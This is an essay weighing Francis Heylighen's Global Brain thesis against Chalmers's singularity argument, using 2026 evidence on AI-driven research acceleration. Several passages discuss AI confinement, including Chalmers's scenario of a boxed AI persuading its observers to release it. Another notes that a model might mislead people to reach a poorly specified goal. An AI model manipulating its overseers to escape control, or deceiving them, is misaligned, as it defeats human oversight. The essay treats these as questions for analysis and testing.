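# Francis Heylighen's case that superintelligence will be a network, not a single AI

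## Chalmers's singularity argument and Heylighen's alternative

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good published an article about what he called an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good inferred that such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought that the first ultraintelligent machine, which he expected by 2000, would be the last thing people ever had to invent.

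David Chalmers, a philosopher then at the Australian National University, argued in 2010 that unless something intervened, an explosion of this kind would lead to machines far more intelligent than any human within centuries. Francis Heylighen works at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. He replied in 2012 that no AI could reach that level on its own. He expects greater-than-human intelligence to come from people, computers and other technologies working together over the internet, a network he calls the Global Brain.

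### The argument in three premises

For decades people discussed Good's idea mostly outside universities, on internet forums and in popular books. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out to give it a form in which a doubter would have to name the step that fails. He first fixes three labels. "AI" is machine intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. "AI+" is machine intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, lies as far above the most intelligent human as that person lies above a mouse. The premises are then:

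1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, absent defeaters.

The conclusion is that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ within centuries, where Chalmers allows an extra century or so for the later steps.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational. People, or the machines themselves, might not want to build successors, or might actively prevent it. If machines lacked the ability to improve on their designers, the third premise would be false, but this would not count as a defeater. Chalmers defines the term narrowly because his conclusion would be close to trivial if "defeater" meant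 "whatever prevents superintelligence".

Chalmers also chose slow time scales on purpose. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers thought the main bottleneck was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

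Chalmers bases the first premise largely on brain emulation, meaning a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce its behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine with law-governed parts, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, designers with foresight should manage it much faster. The second premise depends on AI coming from an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve. A learning algorithm is probably extendible. Chalmers gives biological reproduction as an example of a method that produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible.

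The third premise sets out Good's reasoning in steps. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If AI₁ can create an AI₂ that exceeds it by at least δ, and AI₂ can do the same in turn, then enough repetitions will produce AI++. This reasoning depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He concedes that the thesis might fail, with diminishing returns the most serious possibility.

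Chalmers gives a second version of the argument that works even if intelligence is not a single measurable thing. It requires only a capacity such that systems with more of it can build systems with more still. Programming ability is a candidate. If that capacity correlates with abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, those abilities will grow with it. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which sets aside the question of whether a machine really understands anything or is conscious.

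### Confinement in a virtual world

After making this case, Chalmers asks how people could steer an intelligence explosion towards a good outcome. One of his suggestions is to build early AI and AI+ systems inside a virtual world simulated on a computer. An AI with a physical body could compete with humans for space and energy, or harm them directly. The makers of a simulated AI could watch it act freely within its own world and decide later whether to give it access to theirs.

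Chalmers calls the ideal version a "leakproof singularity" and argues that nobody can achieve it, because observing the virtual world lets information out. A system that knew enough about human psychology could work out how to persuade its observers to release it, for instance by describing the diseases it would cure. Its makers would therefore also have to keep information about humans from leaking in, and even then Chalmers thinks an AI++ that wanted to leave almost certainly would. He still recommends the method for the early stages because he considers it safer than starting with embodied machines. The computer running the simulation would also limit the speed and capacity of anything inside it, so an intelligence explosion there might stay small, which he says "may not be a bad thing".

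The three premises don't require a virtual world. A robot that learned by moving around a city would satisfy them as well as a program in a simulation would, and when Chalmers lists machine learning among the possible paths to AI, he includes exposure to the right sort of environment. Heylighen directs much of his criticism at the closed system. If he is right that intelligence cannot develop in one, the proposal to confine AI to a virtual world loses most of its use, since nothing worth studying would develop there. But he would still have to answer the argument for superintelligence in systems outside the virtual world.

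### Heylighen's road to the Global Brain

Heylighen wrote his doctoral thesis in physics, on the foundations of quantum mechanics and space-time, and later moved towards studying how complex systems organise themselves. In 1989 he started the Principia Cybernetica Project with Cliff Joslyn and the Russian physicist and dissident Valentin Turchin, according to an introduction by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. The project's members tried to work together over computer networks to develop a philosophy based on cybernetics and evolution. The project has been largely dormant since Turchin's death.

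Turchin introduced the idea of a metasystem transition, in which separate systems become parts of a higher-level system. A standard example is the origin of multicellular life, when cells that had lived singly became parts of one body. Heylighen was interested in such transitions before the project existed. In his list of *Scientific Publications*, he describes a 1984 Dutch article as his very first attempt at a theory of them. On his university page, he now applies the concept to humanity, which he believes is going through a metasystem transition towards a higher level of organisation and distributed intelligence.

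In the 1990s, Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen built a small working model of this idea, a web of linked concepts that picked up new associations from the way people used it. His biography on the Principia Cybernetica Web presents it as a simple model for a future intelligent network. Goertzel's profile *Francis Heylighen* contrasts the system with the ideas of Turchin, who imagined brilliant scientists slowly refining one another's concepts. Heylighen and Bollen's system instead pooled everyone's opinions in the hope that the bad ones would cancel out. Heylighen also founded the Global Brain Group, an international discussion forum, in 1996.

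In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen uses the term "Global Brain" as a metaphor for the intelligent network that the people of the planet form together with the knowledge and communication technologies connecting them. A later definition, which the website organism.earth reproduces, does not call it a metaphor and describes a distributed intelligence that emerges from all human and technological agents as they interact over the internet. Heylighen's case against Chalmers needs this second, much stronger claim, because a metaphor cannot be a rival candidate for superintelligence.

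The other half of his outlook is embodied and situated cognition, the view that intelligence consists in, or depends on, continuous interaction between a body and its surroundings. On this view, a brain does more than manipulate symbols, and we cannot expect it to stay intelligent outside its environment. Combined with the metasystem transition, this leads Heylighen to expect that a higher intelligence would form out of people and machines that are already in contact with the world.

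### The two texts

The first text, Heylighen's *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), came out of a symposium on Chalmers's article. Awret (2012) recalls in *Introduction* that he and Chalmers planned the symposium at the closing party of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. They invited philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers and others to comment. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the original article, published the commentaries in two special issues in 2012, with Heylighen's in the first. His title refers to a philosophical thought experiment in which a brain is kept alive in a tank and fed artificial signals. Heylighen uses the brain in a vat to represent any intelligence cut off from a body and the outside world. He argues that intelligence could not arise in such a system because intelligence depends on rich two-way interaction with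 the world through sensing and acting. He proposes a self-organising network of humans and computers instead.

The second text contains more forecast than criticism. Heylighen circulated it in 2013 as *Return to Eden? Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, and HuffPost had published a summary by 2014. It became chapter ten of *The End of the Beginning* (2015), a Humanity+ Press collection edited by Ben Goertzel and the sociologist Ted Goertzel. By then, "Omnipotent Global Intelligence" in the subtitle had become "Global Superintelligence". The chapter describes a near-utopia and the dangers on the way to it. In the abstract of a talk on the same theme, Heylighen called the scenario "fundamentally optimistic" and offered it as a counterweight to predictions of doom, including those about superintelligent robots.

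### A sceptic who expects a singularity

Later in 2012 Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered the 26 contributions and sorted them by attitude. About four endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, and another eleven or so leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical. Heylighen was among the seven or so who expressed "wholehearted" scepticism, along with the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the AI researcher Drew McDermott.

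Heylighen's scepticism seems at odds with his prediction of superhuman intelligence, mostly because he and Chalmers use the word "singularity" differently. People use it loosely for technological change so rapid that its consequences become unpredictable, and strictly for a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers means an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one, ending in superintelligence. Heylighen means a transition beyond which one can no longer extrapolate existing trends, which is closer to the loose sense. This definition is slightly at odds with "Return to Eden?", where he extrapolates present trends to reach his forecast. He is a sceptic by Chalmers's definition because he rejects the idea of an AI that reaches superintelligence by redesigning itself in isolation. He still believes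 in the singularity as he defines it, and on a shorter timetable than Chalmers's. In 2013 he expected the Global Brain to reach its extraordinary abilities within the next few decades.

Chalmers and Heylighen differ in more than wording. Chalmers counts as artificial any mind with non-biological components, including a mind extended by technology in its environment, so a sufficiently intelligent combination of person and machine would qualify as AI+. Awret noticed that this is close to Heylighen's scenario. But Chalmers expects any enhancement that keeps a biological core to be at best the first stage of an explosion, because brains are slow and limited by their architecture, while Heylighen expects people to stay in the network and keep creating knowledge. Replying to the economist Robin Hanson, Chalmers also saw little reason to think that economic and cultural development could, within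 centuries, raise a community's intelligence by as much as human intelligence exceeds a mouse's.

Chalmers complained that Heylighen and three of the other sceptics had voiced their doubts without really engaging his arguments. Awret read the commentary more generously, as an apparent rejection of two steps in the emulation argument, that the brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it. Chalmers's complaint is partly fair, because much of the commentary concerns a closed system that his premises do not require. Still, Heylighen's main claims can be set against the premises one at a time. He holds that intelligence needs a body and a world, which, if true, limits how the first premise could come true (Chalmers's short answer is that engineers can supply both). He also holds that self-improvement in isolation levels off, which would break the chain from AI₁ to AI++ in the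 third premise. Finally, he argues that superintelligence will be distributed across people and their machines, so no single AI will possess it.

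## Whether intelligence needs a body and a world

Heylighen's case against an isolated AI starts from what he takes intelligence to be. His argument in "A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out" runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is continuous adaptation to the world, and it depends on rich sensing and acting.
2. A program confined to a computer can neither sense the world richly nor act on it.
3. Such a program can therefore be at most an expert system, which applies specialists' knowledge within a narrow field.

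The argument depends mostly on its first step. A child learning to pour water watches the level rise, feels the jug getting lighter and tilts it less. Each movement changes what the child perceives, which then guides the next movement. The embodied and situated view holds that thinking develops from loops like this and continues to depend on them. A program that takes in a line of typed symbols and returns another has hardly anything to adapt to.

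Heylighen finds support in CYC, an AI project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Its staff tried to write down common sense one statement at a time, in a logical language that a computer could process. By 2012 they had entered millions of statements, but CYC still had nothing like a person's common sense. Embodied cognition offers an explanation. People know how fast they can walk with a full cup because they have carried cups, and few could state the rule.

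Watson, IBM's question-answering system, is a harder case for Heylighen. It beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, mostly by searching a large store of encyclopedias, articles and other texts, so nobody had to type in its knowledge as rules. Heylighen regards Watson as a passive user of human-written text, which picked out reports by people who had done the seeing and acting.

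One remedy would be to give the AI a body, but Heylighen argues that engineers would find it very difficult to build good enough sensors and limbs, since those of animals evolved over a very long time.

Chalmers replied in 2012 that nothing in his argument equates intelligence with information processing, so it applies equally to a robot that lives among other intelligent systems. Alternatively, engineers could simulate a body and its physical and cultural surroundings along with the brain, and he allowed an extra century for that part of the work. This answers Heylighen's objection in principle, but it also means that if bodies do matter, superintelligence won't be possible until engineers can build much better robots or enormous simulations. Developers ended up training large neural networks on text instead of taking either route.

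### The debate over sensory grounding

The success of these language models revived an older dispute. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in an AI system could mean anything, and answered that a symbol such as "red" must connect at some point to seeing red. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test of intelligence, because it could not connect its words to the world. In March 2023 the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a debate on the question. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was one of three speakers who thought that language models need sensory grounding, and Chalmers was one of the three on the other side.

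In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) imagines a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never had senses or even mental imagery. It might start with arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and going on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. This reasoning doesn't seem to require senses or a body.

Chalmers then looks for a theory of the mind that would rule out such a being. The candidates include the views that thought depends on sensory experience, the body, movement, or tools in the environment. Each view has a weak version, in which some thinking depends on it, and a strong version, in which all thinking does. Chalmers finds the weak versions plausible and the strong ones poorly supported. He and the philosopher Andy Clark wrote the best-known defence of the idea that tools can be part of a mind, and he points out that their argument assumes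 some thinking happens without tools.

A pure thinker still could not fully grasp what "red" or "painful" means, or know how to ride a bicycle. Without any input, it could think about water or a particular person only through an abstract description. Chalmers therefore imagines a second being that can read and write but has no senses beyond language. It can learn about history, science and particular people from what others tell it, much as most of us know about Barack Obama from the news. Chalmers argues that a lack of senses is no reason to say language models can't think, though he does not claim that they do.

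This argument is weaker against Heylighen than against the philosophers of language. It shows at most that a fully developed mind could think without senses, and Heylighen is asking how a mind develops in the first place. Chalmers traces the idea to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully developed and floating in the air, with nothing to see or touch. Chalmers himself thinks it very likely that a human born without any working senses would never learn to think. Language models are better evidence about how minds develop, because they start with no abilities and acquire them in training.

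### Learning, borrowing and acting

Heylighen's first premise combines three claims, and the evidence differs for each: (1) a system must learn through its own body; (2) it must draw on experience of the world, though perhaps someone else's; and (3) it needs a body to act.

The claim about learning through one's own body has fared worst. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had a text-only version and one that also took images. Chalmers reports that the two typically scored the same or nearly the same on law school exams and other standardised tests. He also cites work by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues on models that learn about colours and spatial directions from text. These models represent the relations between colours in nearly the same way as models that also learn from images. They can learn that orange lies between red and yellow, though they may not learn what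 orange looks like. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour in his case for superintelligence, so a difference that hardly affects behaviour does little to block his argument.

Language models weaken much less the claim that intelligence must draw on someone's experience, since people saw the colours and wrote about them. Chalmers accepts that the models have an "indirect sort of sensory grounding", because the word "water" reaches them through a chain of speakers who had encountered water. Heylighen's description of Watson also fits these models, but he meant it as a severe limitation, and borrowed experience has turned out to be much less limiting than he supposed. He also thought that intelligence required continuous contact with the world. A language model gets most of its knowledge from text written before its training began, so a record of past contact can replace much of that continuous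 contact.

Acting requires a body only when it involves moving things. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, describes a project in which an unreleased version worked on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study the prime numbers. A staff member who was not a mathematician asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Told to try again, it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, other instances of the model that worked on parts of the task. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs, tested their ideas against known values thousands of times and reviewed one another's work. The project did not prove the hypothesis, but it produced a new lower bound.

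Like the child pouring, the subagents did something, got a result and changed what they did next. They worked through a computer, with far less sensory detail, but it was enough for their task. When a task does need hands, people can do the physical part. The Donders Institute's blog post *But aren’t the Chatbots already embodied?* describes chatbots as acting through the bodies of their users, who respond and adapt to what they read. Heylighen could welcome that description, because it makes the person and the machine parts of one system.

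Heylighen was right that bodies are hard to build. In 2023, when GPT-4 was passing exams, robots still struggled with ordinary housework, and in 2026 robotics remains well behind software. But he expected abstract thought to grow out of bodily skill, and developers have had more success starting with abstract thought. Chalmers cites evidence that a text-only model needs only brief extra training to apply what it has learned to controlling a body. An early example of this order was Google DeepMind's RT-2, a 2023 robot controller built from a model that had learned from text and images on the web. Slow progress in robotics has therefore not held up progress in mathematics or programming.

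### The 3-SAT algorithm

A result from October 2026 tests the claim that a program without a body can be at most an expert system. It concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The task is to decide whether a set of variables can each be assigned true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition has three parts, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and is met if at least one part is true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible assignments, so checking them all quickly becomes infeasible.

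Faster methods exist, but most researchers assumed there was a limit to how much faster they could get. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains this assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis holds that for some fixed number c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn). If c were 0.1, for example, every ten extra variables would double the work. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999, and other researchers used it to argue that many further problems are hard.

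The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows, so it is eventually faster than 2^(cn) for every fixed positive c. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 "with 14M output tokens and no human input". (A token is a word or part of a word.) Researchers at the company then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. OpenAI announced a refutation by its own model in the same month, and both companies produced computer-checkable versions of their proofs.

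An expert system could not have done this, because the experts did not have the knowledge to put into it. The result went far beyond what specialists such as Fortnow had foreseen. In 2022 he wrote that computer science was a long way from an AI that could fill in the details of one of his papers and verify the proof. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine that AI models would be finding the proofs themselves within five years.

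Heylighen's best available reply is that mathematics is a closed puzzle. The rules of 3-SAT fit into a paragraph, and a computer can check a proof without any information about the outside world. Success in such a domain is weak evidence of an ability to run a company or treat a patient, where nobody can write down all the rules and the only way to find out whether a plan works is to try it.

The algorithm's lack of practical use gives this answer some support. Fortnow predicts that it will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique that practical solvers rely on. In OpenAI's version, the exponent is proportional to n × log log n / √(log n). For a million variables, with logarithms to base 2, the factor multiplying n is still about 0.97, so the improvement over checking every assignment is tiny at any realistic size, even before counting the hidden constants. Practical solvers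 do well because the problems engineers bring to them have structure, and people have to look at real cases to find out what that structure is.

Heylighen could add that humans wrote the model's training text. "No human input" describes the model's search for the algorithm, not its training. Anthropic's paper lists 92 references, including work on tensors, counting problems and earlier limits for 3-SAT. Without the mathematicians who wrote that literature, the model would have had much less to work with.

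Both points are correct, but they weaken Heylighen's thesis. He had argued that a program without senses and limbs could be no more than an expert system, and he did not exempt mathematics. If he exempts it now, he also has to decide whether to exempt programming, since a computer can check much of it in a similar way, and programming ability alone could be enough for the second version of Chalmers's argument. The human origin of the text shows that AI depends on what people have already learned, but not that it can go no further than they did. In the 3-SAT result, an AI did go further.

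### Knowing what matters

Heylighen has another reason for doubting an isolated AI, which concerns values. Any situation offers far more facts to notice and actions to try than a system could ever work through. People cope because some things matter to them more than others. Heylighen traces these values to evolution, which gave us hunger and fear, to culture, and to personal experience. A program that has none of these sources cannot tell what is important, so it has no way to direct its own thinking. (He also takes the lack of values to be a reason why self-improvement would slow down.)

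Chalmers replied that Heylighen's only ground for this is that values require a rich environment, so an AI that has one would avoid the problem. The reply is sound, but it grants that values require a rich environment, and language models suggest that they don't. Their training text is full of judgements about what is worth doing, and developers then train them further on people's ratings of their answers. In Anthropic's zeta function project, a person chose the goal, and the model selected which of hundreds of ideas to drop and which to pursue. Its sense of which ideas were promising came from culture, as Heylighen would expect, but the model had not lived in a culture.

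Heylighen has since traced values to an organism's need to keep itself alive. In *Why LLMs are Not Sentient* (2026), he argues that language models have no feelings because they do not maintain themselves. A living organism has to find energy, repair damage and fend off threats, or it dies. Some states are therefore good for it and others bad, and feelings evolved to register the difference. Nothing is good or bad for a language model in this way. He concludes that worries about AI rebelling against humanity are misplaced, and that the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, is "much less severe" for present-day systems than many people assume.

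This is hard to reconcile with his 2012 argument. If language models have no stake in anything, then a system without values of its own found the 3-SAT algorithm, and it must have had some way to tell which steps were worth taking. Heylighen could reply that it borrowed the values of the people who wrote its training text. But then an AI can direct its thinking without having a life to protect, and the lack of such a life limits at most what the AI would want, not its intelligence.

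### Confining an AI that has read about people

Chalmers feared that a confined AI would manipulate its makers into releasing it, which Heylighen called a "paranoid fantasy". His view is reasonable given his premises, under which a program that has never dealt with the world would not become very intelligent and would know too little about people to influence them.

Heylighen's premises do not describe the systems developers later built. A language model learns about people from an enormous amount of their writing, including writing about persuasion, trust and deceit. Like Chalmers's reader without senses, it could know a great deal about human beings, whether or not it understands them as we do. Developers also connect many of these models to the internet and let them run commands on computers, so an argument about brains in vats gives no assurance about them.

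Heylighen can still argue, as his 2026 essay suggests, that a language model would have no motive to manipulate anyone. In 2012 he dismissed the danger because he thought an AI would be incapable of manipulation, whereas this argument relies on the AI having no survival of its own to care about. It is a weaker defence, because a system without feelings can still do harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it, if they specified the goal badly or if misleading them helps to achieve it. Calling the danger a "fantasy" does not settle whether a particular model would behave this way, which has to be tested.

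A confined AI could be more useful than Heylighen's argument implied. A model needs no contact with the outside world to work on problems like 3-SAT, or on much else in mathematics, so its developers could keep it off the internet and limit what it could do directly. But Chalmers's proposal also depended on keeping information about humans from reaching the AI, and developers give that up when they train a model on human text. The people who read its answers would still be dealing with a system that knows a lot about them.

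## Whether self-improvement levels off

Heylighen also argues that a program in a sealed computer could not redesign itself into a superintelligence, even if he is wrong that intelligence needs a body and the program could become as intelligent as a person. In his view, a closed system that keeps applying a process to its own output approaches a fixed point, a state that the process no longer changes. The chain of improvements in Chalmers's third premise would then start as Chalmers describes but later stop.

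### Square roots and compilers

Heylighen illustrates levelling off with repeated square roots. Starting from 100, they give 10, 3.16, 1.78 and 1.33, and keep approaching 1, which is its own square root. Any positive starting number leads toward 1. From 0.01, the sequence rises through 0.1, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.75. This rise toward a limit is closer to what he expects of a self-improving AI.

His other example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Many compilers also rearrange those instructions to make them faster, and a compiler can do this to its own code. Heylighen imagines that the first pass makes the compiler twice as fast, the second makes it 1.3 times as fast again, and the third 1.1 times, for a total speedup of about 2.9 times. If later gains kept shrinking at a similar rate, its speed would level off at roughly three times the original.

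These figures are only illustrative, and a real compiler would stop improving sooner. A compiler can run faster after compiling its own code, but its methods stay the same, so its output stops changing after a pass or two. This supports Heylighen's point about compilers. But an AI that did research would be looking for better methods, and a process that changes its own rule need not behave like one that repeats the same rule.

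### Gains that shrink

Even when the rule stays the same, the result depends on which rule it is. Repeated doubling gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on without limit. Squaring leaves 1 unchanged, as taking the square root does, but repeated squaring turns 1.1 into 1.21, 1.46, 2.14, 4.59 and then 21. Heylighen therefore needs a reason to think that AI research is more like taking square roots than squaring, and the fact that a system applies a process to itself isn't such a reason.

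In a simple model of self-improvement, each gain is r times the one before, and the total depends heavily on r. If r is less than 1, the total approaches a ceiling equal to the first gain divided by (1 − r). With a first gain of 10 and r = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the ceiling is 20. The ceiling rises to 100 with r = 0.9 and to 1,000 with r = 0.99. There is no ceiling if r is 1, when every gain is 10, or above 1, when each gain is larger than the last.

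The total can also grow without limit while the gains keep shrinking, if r rises towards 1. For example, if the gain at each step is 10 divided by the step number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the total eventually passes any number. But it takes more than 12,000 steps to pass 100, so Heylighen could still call this levelling off for practical purposes.

Any particular machine must have some ceiling, because a computer of fixed size can run only a finite number of different programs. But Heylighen concedes that the ceiling may lie far above human level. This greatly weakens his argument, because the AI++ that Chalmers's conclusion requires is an enormous but finite distance above us. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its progress flattened out, but by then it was stronger than the best existing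 chess program, which was already far better than any human player. Chess is a much narrower problem than designing an AI, but AlphaZero is an example of a nearly closed system that levelled off well above human level.

### The exchange with McDermott

Chalmers's short reply to Heylighen on levelling off dealt only with the argument from values. He said more in his answer to Drew McDermott, who had objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series because they require each system to exceed its predecessor by at least δ, a fixed positive amount. If δ is 1, for instance, gains of 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 fail to meet the requirement at the fifth step.

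This definition keeps the argument valid, but it doesn't guarantee that AI systems will produce successors that satisfy it. Chalmers accepts that one can still ask whether the steps continue. His case that they do depends on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it.

McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that he needs only a small extension to get from AI to AI+. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. He calls this "hill-leaping", as opposed to hill-climbing, in which a designer makes small improvements until no further small change helps. He admits he has no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible, but he would be extremely surprised if evolution had nearly exhausted what computation allows.

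If self-improvement did level off, greater speed and numbers might make up for some of the lost improvement. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, even if its algorithms were close to the best possible. So a ceiling on the quality of thinking would not by itself prevent something close to a singularity.

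He also relays how a teacher in a Berkeley audience parodied the argument. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, until there was a "teaching explosion". But a teacher who is 10% better probably doesn't produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the capacity of human brains may limit how far training can go. The two cases differ because an AI designer can change the system that does the learning as well as the lessons. Still, proportionality may fail in teaching, so we need evidence that it holds in AI research.

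### Open and closed systems

Heylighen supports his examples with a more general theory of systems, drawing on W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, and the chemist Ilya Prigogine. Ashby argued that a system left to follow its own unchanging laws settles into some form of equilibrium. Prigogine studied open systems, which exchange energy and matter with their surroundings and can build up structure rather than lose it.

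Heylighen's evidence from computing comes from artificial life, simulations in which digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete. Complexity in these simulations increases for a while and then stagnates. This is relevant because researchers hoped they would keep producing new forms, as nature does. But the organisms evolve by blind variation in very small worlds. They can't work out why evolution has stalled and rewrite the simulation, as an AI researcher would try to do.

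It is also unclear how closely a modern AI company resembles a closed system. An AI that helps with research there can read new papers on the internet and run experiments. The company keeps bringing in data, chips, electricity and people. An experiment run entirely on the company's computers is a borderline case, but it still gives the AI results it did not have before.

Some recent progress clearly came from outside the AI systems themselves. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of the public datasets and model designs of 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Part of the improvement in data came from collecting more of the web and part from better filtering, which an AI could do without any new text. The models were far smaller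 than commercial ones, so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

Heylighen could take this as confirmation that intelligence grows through contact with the world. But if open systems can keep growing, his argument gives no reason to expect AI research, as companies actually do it, to level off. He expects the intelligence of the Global Brain, an open system, to keep exploding. To show that AI research will level off, he would need evidence of diminishing returns in the research itself.

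### The returns to AI research

AI progress as a whole has not levelled off yet. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Its *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, from December 2025, estimates that each year, developers need about a sixth of the training computation they needed the year before to reach the same capability. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

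An AI could give its successors better algorithms without waiting for new chips, so progress in algorithms supports Chalmers's third premise. But much of that progress came from human researchers, and the premise requires AI systems to take over their work.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how far this has happened at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.

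METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

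A doubled pace is also compatible with steep diminishing returns. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace takes about ten times as much research labour. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress on their own. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that two-to-three-fold speedup, or four to nine times. The rest of the increase comes from researchers using up the easier ideas sooner.

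Doubling the pace of progress may take about ten times the labour, and sustaining the faster pace takes more and more. Cotra does not conclude that progress will stall, because better models can supply more labour. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions how much of the speed-up comes from AI. It uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour with the same compute makes progress only about 3.5 times faster, while ten times both makes it ten times faster. A company whose researchers became much more productive would therefore have a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. If Anthropic did so, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Kaplan likewise calls compute "perhaps the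 most important resource" for AI research.

These estimates leave open whether the process could sustain itself with a fixed stock of chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains a measure that many models use to answer this, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. (Davidson calls it r, but it is not the ratio between successive gains described above.) If AI does all the research, a value above 1 means that better algorithms add research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find, so progress accelerates. A value below 1 means that software keeps improving, but slowly, which Davidson calls a "fizzle". In that case, Heylighen would be right that there would be no explosion, even if self-improvement had no fixed point.

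Past data may overstate this value. Some algorithms help only a little in small training runs but a lot in large ones, and companies have been increasing the size of their runs. In Davidson's invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times more efficient at a small scale and 4 times more efficient at a large one. If the number of chips were fixed, researchers could not count on the larger gain. Davidson guesses that the correction is small, given how companies probably measure progress, but wants them to publish the data needed to check. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI think the debate relies on shaky data and assumptions, and say experiments are the best way to improve it.

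### Where AI still falls short

Tests of AI on research tasks show where the self-improvement loop is incomplete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later their scores were close to the maximum.

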